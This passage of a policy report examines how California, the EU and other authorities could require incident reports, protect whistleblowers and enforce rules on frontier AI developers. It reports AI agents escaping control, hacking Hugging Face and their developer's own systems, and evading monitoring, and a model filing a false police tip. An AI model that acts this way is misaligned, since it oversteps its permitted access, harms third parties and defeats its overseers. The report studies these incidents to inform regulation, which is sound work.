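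If experts with that much access needed weeks, nobody can expect a full explanation within 24 hours. An early report should cover simpler matters, such as whose systems the model reached, whether it is still active and what the company has done to stop it. The explanation can come later, but only if the rules require it. The Code's system of updates and a final report is therefore much better than SB 53, which lets a developer amend its report but doesn't require it to.

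The investigation also shows why a voluntary inquiry is a weak substitute for an official one. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators would cover, excluded its agents' later break-in to its own computers, and could redact nearly anything that wasn't public. It seems to have used this power lightly, and it gave the investigators more data when they pointed out gaps. But Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An official investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

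### A false tip to the police

The second case did far less damage. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating it might have information about one of them.

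The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the message in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator. Anthropic also notified the other government agencies that its models had affected, and briefed the White House.

SB 53 almost certainly didn't require a report. The tip injured nobody and didn't deceive Anthropic. The model was also a Haiku, Anthropic's line of small models, so it was probably well below the law's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving smaller models. In January 2026, LawAI could name only two companies publicly known to be frontier developers under the law, OpenAI and xAI.

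Even AB 1's 24-hour deadline might not have shortened the 81 days by much. A reporting deadline doesn't speed up discovery, so the effect would depend on how long Anthropic took to notice the false tip. A company that lets a model act on live websites could reasonably be required to review what the model did there within, say, a week.

The case also shows that a report to a state emergency office may not reach the people who most need it. Philadelphia's police could have checked their records the same day if someone had told them. Data breach laws often require companies to notify people whose information has leaked. SB 53 has no comparable duty to tell the owner of a website or computer that a model has interfered with it, and adding one would place very little burden on developers.

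### What developers should have to report

#### Near misses

A law that requires reports only of serious harm is easy to obey but produces very little information. Suppose one in every 1,000 cases of a model escaping its limits causes serious harm. After 500 such cases, there is still a 61% chance that none has caused serious harm (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). The official record would be empty, and officials might conclude that models were well under control.

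Reports of near misses would give them 500 cases to study. One of the investigators of the July attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. If that is possibly right, a law that requires reports only after deaths is badly designed. For decades, American pilots have been able to report close calls to a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them, and they usually gain some protection from penalties for honest mistakes.

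#### Tests and internal use

SB 53 doesn't exclude incidents during internal use from reporting, and the report form has a specific question about internal use. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and describe risks the company foresees, so they can't replace reports of actual incidents.

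Tests are harder to handle. The law has to exempt some of them, or a developer would have to file a report whenever a test for deception found any. But the exemption depends on what the test was designed for, and several incidents in 2026, including those at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, began as tests but reached real people or systems.

A clearer rule would exempt a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment. If a model accesses a stranger's computer, it doesn't matter to the owner that this happened during a test. The rule should also cover outside testers, because SB 53 requires only developers to report.

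#### Public or confidential reports

Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature reasoned that the reports could contain information that threatens public safety, which is a sound reason to withhold a report describing an unfixed flaw. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, because lawyers who expect a lawsuit will advise a company to write down as little as possible. California, for example, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

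But secrecy stops customers, researchers and rival developers from learning anything useful, and the public can't tell whether the office acted on a report. Time limits would settle most of this conflict. The office could warn affected organisations immediately, tell other developers about the technical fault within days, and publish an account after 90 days, leaving out only details that would still help an attacker.

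#### Too many reports or too few

A broad definition of a reportable incident could overwhelm a small office. If five developers each reported 200 suspicious events a month, the office would receive 12,000 reports a year. At two hours each, reviewing them would take about 13 full-time staff, who might overlook the important one. With a definition as narrow as SB 53's, the office may have nothing to do for years and no experience when a serious case arrives.

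Developers could file a full report whenever a model gets into an outside system without permission, deceives its monitors or copies weights, and list all other incidents monthly, with one line for each. Officials could then ask for more about any line that looks odd. The list would also show trends, such as a jump from 20 attempts to evade monitoring in one month to 90 in the next. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues write that some early choices have long-lasting effects, including how to sort incident information. California should make that choice before reports start to accumulate.

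### Employees as a source of information

Even with a good definition, the company decides whether an event meets it. If managers decide that an event doesn't count, their own staff may be the only people who can tell the government otherwise. California protects some of those staff, depending on who they are, what they disclose and whom they tell.

| Who speaks | What they disclose | Whom they tell | Protection in California |
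|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee | A violation of the law, such as a missing incident report | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Yes, under general labour law |
| A "covered employee" | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | Yes, under SB 53 |
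| Any other employee | The same danger | The same people | None under SB 53 |
| A contractor or outside evaluator | Either | Anyone | Generally none |

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI points out that this could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Until then, an engineer who discovers a serious risk has to decide whether to report it without knowing whether they are covered.

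The governor's expert panel had recommended that whistleblower protections cover all employees, contractors and third parties. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, State Senator Scott Wiener made or accepted narrower terms while bargaining with industry in the final weeks before the bill passed. Leaving out contractors is an especially large gap because developers often hire them to attack and test models, so they may see a problem before any permanent employee does.

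Another difficulty is that a covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. Read literally, the threshold of more than 50 casualties in a single incident would exclude a warning about 49 deaths, unless the company was also breaking a law. It might also exclude a warning about a model that threatened hundreds of people in separate incidents. Few engineers can estimate casualties that precisely, and the cautious ones will probably keep quiet. LawAI notes that New York's existing whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a danger of significant harm to even one person.

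#### Reporting inside the company

A large developer must let covered employees raise concerns anonymously. It must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, excluding any whom the employee has accused. This is a good way to get bad news to officers and directors when a manager would rather not pass it on.

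An employee can use the anonymous channel in good faith, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their concern. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported worry may therefore have no claim under the law if the company identifies and fires them.

#### What happens after retaliation

An employee who sues need only show that their protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the much stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and can make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees.

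The official penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.002% of a year's revenue, so an employee lawsuit is the stronger deterrent. AB 1 would strengthen these protections, though its sponsor's summary gives no details.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides of the dispute.

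OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out, but it didn't publicly describe what the three had shared.

The researchers set out their version in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI models monitorable, and according to the letter he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. All three feared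 that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the material. A safety researcher could share something dangerous, such as an unfixed security flaw, or a company could use a vague confidentiality rule to remove people who are too frank with an investigator. A whistleblower law has to deal with both possibilities, and SB 53 doesn't settle several parts of this case.

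As safety researchers, the three may well have been covered employees, depending on their exact duties. They would also need to have disclosed a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If the Hugging Face attack wasn't a critical safety incident, information about it might not count as either, however important it was to METR.

The choice of recipient could be an even bigger problem. METR is not a government authority, and its staff are not OpenAI managers, so telling METR something doesn't fit any of the channels SB 53 lists. Korbak's conversations with METR could therefore be unprotected even if he is right about everything. The rules that make it hard for OpenAI to justify a dismissal in court apply only after an employee shows that the disclosure was protected.

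This is a serious gap, because the METR investigation depended on OpenAI staff answering questions and collecting data. If employees think they could be fired for a frank answer, investigators will hear only what management has approved. The law should therefore protect employees who give an evaluator information relevant to its work, whether their company engaged the evaluator or the state assigned it.

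Companies would still need to protect some secrets. They could list in advance the few things that staff may not hand over directly, such as model weights, passwords and customers' private data, and name an official who can receive them instead. A company that wanted to fire someone for talking to an evaluator would have to identify which listed item the person had disclosed. If the employee disputed it, a neutral decision-maker could review the material privately and rule within weeks. OpenAI may have had a case that would pass this test, and if so, the procedure would have cleared it of suspicion of punishing dissent.

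AB 1 would be a convenient place for such a rule. Its embedded evaluators would work beside the staff every day, so employees would probably take many of their concerns to the evaluators first.

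## Enforcing the rules

An authority might learn of a breach from an incident report or a worried employee. It can then, in rising order of force, demand documents, order the company to fix the problem, fine it, sue it, restrict or withdraw a model, or stop a training run. The European Union has most of these powers on paper, while American states usually have to ask a judge.

| Power | EU | California | New York and Illinois | Only proposed |
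|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes, under general law | Yes, under general law | AB 1: emergency orders to disclose information |
| Order a correction | Yes, backed by fines | Through a court | Through a court | AB 1: emergency orders to contain an incident |
| Fine | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, through a court | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Great American AI Act: up to $1 million a day |
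| Sue | Not needed, though the company can appeal to the EU's courts | Yes | Yes | |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | Yes | Through a court | Through a court | AB 1: emergency orders |
| Suspend training | No express power | Through a court | Through a court | AB 1: emergency orders |

The EU's powers to enforce its duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Until then, California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws on frontier models that anyone can enforce.

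### Demanding documents

An investigation often begins with a *subpoena*, a legal demand for documents or testimony. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served one on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). It was part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Bonta didn't need SB 53 to issue it, because the state had general investigative powers long before SB 53.

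The demand produced less than he wanted. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*) alleges that the company answered with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the complaint it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson describes an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, including detailed technical and independent reports.

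Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can publish a lot about one attack and very little about 80 other incidents. An attorney general can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, but this takes time, and officials first have to know roughly what is missing. Anthropic searched some 481 million transcripts after its own incidents, so a demand for "all records" would overwhelm a state office. A more useful demand would cover every run in which an agent reached an outside system, including the date, the system and what staff did about it.

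The European Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer, and can demand access to the model to run its own tests. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a post on a small news blog, cites a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, probably because it covers models on the European market, while some of the agents ran on models that nobody outside the company could use. The requests appear to be the only publicly reported use of the new powers so far.

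The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent its own document demands to both companies on 14 October, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can put the company under an order and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation.

### Correction orders in the EU

If documents or tests reveal a serious risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce it. Its AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. If talks fail, the Commission can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, and can fine the developer for refusing.

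A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can stop serving European customers the same day it receives a withdrawal order. But the order doesn't stop the company from using the model elsewhere, and it comes too late to prevent the spread of weights that are already public.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a company can make an extra $50 million by skipping a month of tests. If it cares only about money, a fine deters it only if

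chance of getting caught × fine > gain

If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the fine has to exceed $500 million. The last column of this table shows how long a violation would have to last for a penalty of $1 million a day to reach the necessary amount.

| Chance of getting caught | Fine needed to cancel a $50 million gain | Days needed at $1 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion | 1,000 |
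| 10% | $500 million | 500 |
| 25% | $200 million | 200 |
| 50% | $100 million | 100 |

Under California's SB 53, the Attorney General enforces the civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. If the company has a 10% chance of being caught, the maximum penalty for one violation would cost it an average of $100,000, or 0.2% of the $50 million it gained. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would keep $49 million. The state would need to prove 500 violations to reach the amount in the table. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law without risking this fine.

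The sums look even smaller beside the companies' revenue. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had taken in $17 billion in the third quarter. That is about $128,000 a minute, so the company took in the equivalent of the maximum fine in just under eight minutes.

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is about 11 days of revenue for a company of any size. If Anthropic earned $17 billion every quarter for a year, the maximum would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's. But the maximum lags behind a fast-growing company's revenue because it is based on the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, and a full year at that rate would cap the fine at $168 million.

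Even a $2 billion fine may not deter a company from hiding a bad test result. In the earlier example of a model worth $100 million a week, the company would gain $600 million by hiding the result and avoiding a six-week delay. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $6 billion to outweigh that gain. Raising the chance to 30% would lower the required fine to about $2 billion, so better detection can deter as effectively as a much larger fine.

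This is a good reason to combine fines with the embedded evaluators and whistleblower protections that AB 1 proposes. Lawmakers could also pay employees who report violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. No single SB 53 fine could be large enough to qualify. Large fines also give companies a reason to confess in exchange for leniency. Suppose a company discovers its own breach and has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $500 million. It should accept a reduced fine of $20 million for confessing, since silence would cost it $50 million on average. At the same odds under SB 53, silence would cost $100,000 on average, so the state could offer very little by reducing the fine.

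Taking back a company's profits from a violation is a weak deterrent by itself. If a company gains $50 million from a violation and has a 10% chance of getting caught, it still keeps $45 million on average. To cancel out the expected gain, the state would have to fine the company $500 million, or $450 million if it also took back the profits.

Companies don't make decisions purely by this formula. An engineer who misconfigures a test isn't weighing the risk of a fine, and publicity also affects what companies do. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point. But disclosure works only if companies tell the truth even when it hurts them, and a fine equal to eight minutes of revenue gives them little reason to do that.

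Managers may care more about their own liability than about the company's money. Florida's attorney general, for example, has sued Sam Altman as well as OpenAI (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

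The complaint's title page cites two bodies of law, but not SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The state argues that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its experiments but deliberately removed safeguards from the models and missed signs that agents were escaping. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

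The other theory is *public nuisance*, which covers conduct that harms the health, safety or property of a whole community, such as polluting a river. Bonta argues that unsafe experiments put anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk and leave them to pay for protection.

He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and, as Boone reports, give up any profits from practices he considers unlawful. The penalties could be much larger than SB 53's. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can count violations by the number of people the company misled. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled a million users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

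California passed SB 53 specifically for frontier developers, but a year later it brought its biggest case under laws written to address pollution and dishonest selling. This is strong evidence that SB 53 needs better enforcement powers.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. This is a fair argument for rules that cover the whole industry, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own controls. The nuisance claim looks harder to prove because the attack did limited damage and much of the state's concern is about future incidents.

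The case has only just begun, and suits like it can be very slow. California counties and cities sued lead paint makers under public nuisance law in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019. That would be far too slow to control AI models that companies replace every few months. Bonta could ask for a temporary order much sooner, but he would have to persuade a judge before the evidence was complete. One early benefit of the suit is *discovery*, the exchange of evidence before a trial. A judge supervises it and can punish OpenAI for withholding documents, so the suit may produce records that the subpoenas didn't.

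### The nonprofits' suit and the other states

Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had asked the same court for much more. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI joined, targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop these companies from developing or deploying new models.

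The groups also rely on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- making AI systems that improve themselves;
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

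Hacking is already illegal, but no California statute forbids developing superintelligence, so that part of the claim is much more novel. The groups rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Such a warning shows that a company knew about a danger, but a judge still has to find that creating the danger breaks the law.

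Unlike the Attorney General, private groups have to show that the practice cost them money or property. The plaintiffs say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat, an argument with some support in a 2023 California Supreme Court decision about the insurer Aetna. Even if they win, they can't collect civil penalties, so their suit depends on getting a court order. A judge seems unlikely to freeze an entire industry under a general consumer law, but might order something narrower, such as a ban on running hacking tests with internet access.

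By 13 November no court had ruled on the complaint and no defendant had filed a response.

Florida made a narrower request in September, when it asked the judge in its June lawsuit to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The motion was still pending in November. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The timing suggests that a suit can add pressure before a court rules, though OpenAI had many other reasons to pause after that summer.

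Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They want penalties and a court order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are "aligned with human values". No accepted test for this exists, so a judge who granted the request would have to devise one or appoint someone to do so.

### Emergency orders and shutdown

AB 1 would let California act without waiting for a lawsuit to finish. According to Newsweek, the state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says the office could use these orders to contain a critical safety incident or make a company disclose information about one.

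In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. In September 2026, he ordered a review meant to advance an AI "kill switch", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of the measures he told agencies to consider had been in the vetoed bill.

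Suspending a training run loses little work, because developers regularly save copies of the weights and can resume from the last one. If the run used 50,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each, leaving them idle would cost $2.4 million a day, or about $34 million for a two-week suspension. The company might lose much more from a late launch, but it could use the chips for something else in the meantime.

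That flexibility makes the order harder to check, because electricity records can't show whether a busy cluster is still training the forbidden model. Officials would need access to the company's logs, or an embedded evaluator who could see what the cluster is running.

Shutting down a model that people already use can do harm, for instance if a hospital's software depends on it. An order should therefore be as narrow as the danger allows. If agents are breaking into websites, the state could make the company cut their internet access while leaving its ordinary chatbot running. If the model is giving out instructions for a weapon, the order might have to cover every customer. The developer should have to prepare and practise these options in advance, so that it knows which systems run on the model before an emergency happens.

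Emergency powers also depend on early warning. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI found out after it was over. If the state had issued an order an hour after OpenAI notified it, the order would have come too late to stop the attack, but it could have halted similar experiments while investigators worked out what had happened.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from the Biden years, looked for existing federal powers that could be used to oversee frontier AI. The most promising included export controls, the FTC's consumer protection powers and the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president influence industry for national defence. In theory, the president could use that Act to allocate scarce chips only to companies that met safety conditions, but no president has used the allocation power since the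 end of the Cold War. The memo's short answer to whether existing law could support full oversight is "no".

The FTC has occasionally made a company destroy a model. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app Everalbum had to delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. That case was about privacy, but it shows that an order against an AI company can go beyond a fine.

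### Liability and insurance

A company that harms people may have to pay them even if no regulator investigates it. In an ordinary *negligence* case, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The prospect of damages gives the company a reason to be careful and the victim a reason to investigate.

Insurers can turn that distant risk into a yearly cost. If an insurer thinks a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million claim, it has to charge at least $10 million for full cover. If a $3 million security programme would halve that chance, the premium could fall by $5 million, more than covering the cost of the programme. The insurer also has its own money at stake when it inspects the company.

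This works best for harms that are fairly common and not too large. Insurers set prices from past claims, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes. The nonprofits' complaint cites a November 2026 share-offering document in which Anthropic warns that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It can also be hard to prove who caused the harm. If a terrorist makes a pathogen with help from a chatbot, two textbooks and a stolen laboratory sample, the developer will argue that its model made little difference.

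The deeper problem is that a company can't pay more than it has, which also distorts decisions about delaying a release. If an accident does $1 trillion in damage and the company has $50 billion, at least 95% of the damage goes uncompensated.

The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act. Each reactor's operator has to buy private insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at about that level. A shared fund would give AI companies a reason to watch each other's safety. But $16 billion would cover only 16% of a $100 billion disaster.

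Another approach is to charge companies for near misses. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages when an accident could easily have been much worse. For example, if an AI agent did $10 million in damage and a jury found that its developer had taken a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, the court would add $100 million to the award, the average cost of that risk. The company would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe could bankrupt it.

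Courts may resist this because the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual damages, which is the ratio in this example. Juries would also have to estimate the odds of something that has never happened. Liability is therefore a poor substitute for regulation where one mistake could bankrupt the company, though it is a useful supplement for ordinary accidents.

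### Who may enforce

The states have done most of the enforcing so far, and some members of Congress want to limit what states can do. The Great American AI Act, a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would for three years *preempt*, or displace, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use and deploy them (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

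A document from Trahan's office says that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Congress would write the standards, and state attorneys general could still enforce them. Roll Call points out that the draft itself doesn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

The federal law would allow much larger fines. A developer that broke its safety requirements for 180 days could owe up to $180 million, compared with up to $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. A state attorney general might reasonably prefer the federal law for that reason alone.

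But states would lose the power to write stricter rules. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum into a maximum. Three years is also a long time in this field. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as estimated earlier, the compute needed for a given level of ability would fall about 200-fold before states could act again.

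The draft would probably block an emergency order under AB 1 to stop training, because that order regulates development. An order to stop a public release regulates deployment and might survive. California could then stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but not from using it to build the next one. Bonta's suit would probably survive too, because unfair competition and nuisance laws apply to every business and don't "specifically" regulate AI. OpenAI's lawyers would surely argue otherwise, since Bonta wants the court to change how the company develops its models.

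States have resisted federal limits on their AI laws before. In 2025 a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general opposed a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to convince judges. Bonta told Newsweek that continued state leadership was "critical", and California lawmakers introduced AB 1 and SB 27 even though the federal draft could conflict with both.

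Companies reasonably object to answering to 50 different rulebooks. The federal floor in Trahan's November version of the FRONTIER Act could partly address this by giving every state the same basic definitions and report forms. The case for fully overriding state rules would be stronger if Congress had already built a federal agency able to do the states' work.

### Staff and skills

An enforcement office needs staff who can use its powers. The first page of California's complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. The evidence against OpenAI includes more than 70,000 messages and files that AI agents exchanged. At a minute each, one person would need about seven months of full-time work to read them, and would also have to understand what the agents were doing. Even the expert outside investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools.

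AB 1 would give the emergency powers to the Office of Emergency Services, which is best known for responding to fires and earthquakes. The office has experience acting quickly on incomplete information and has dispatchers on duty at all hours, but it doesn't have a large staff who can tell whether an agent has escaped its test environment. According to Mowshowitz, the bill also has a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. That center could hire people with this expertise.

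A team of fifteen people could be useful, and at $400,000 each, including benefits and equipment, it would cost $6 million a year. It should include engineers who can read training logs, security specialists, a biologist or two, and lawyers who have already worked with the others before an emergency. The salaries would be unusually high for a state government, though modest for an AI company. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* points out that the Defense Production Act lets federal agencies hire some experts outside normal civil service rules and pay them more. States would need similar exceptions.

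Fines shouldn't pay for this team, because its income would then depend on finding violations. A fixed fee on large developers would be steadier. Five companies splitting $6 million a year would each pay $1.2 million, slightly more than the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.
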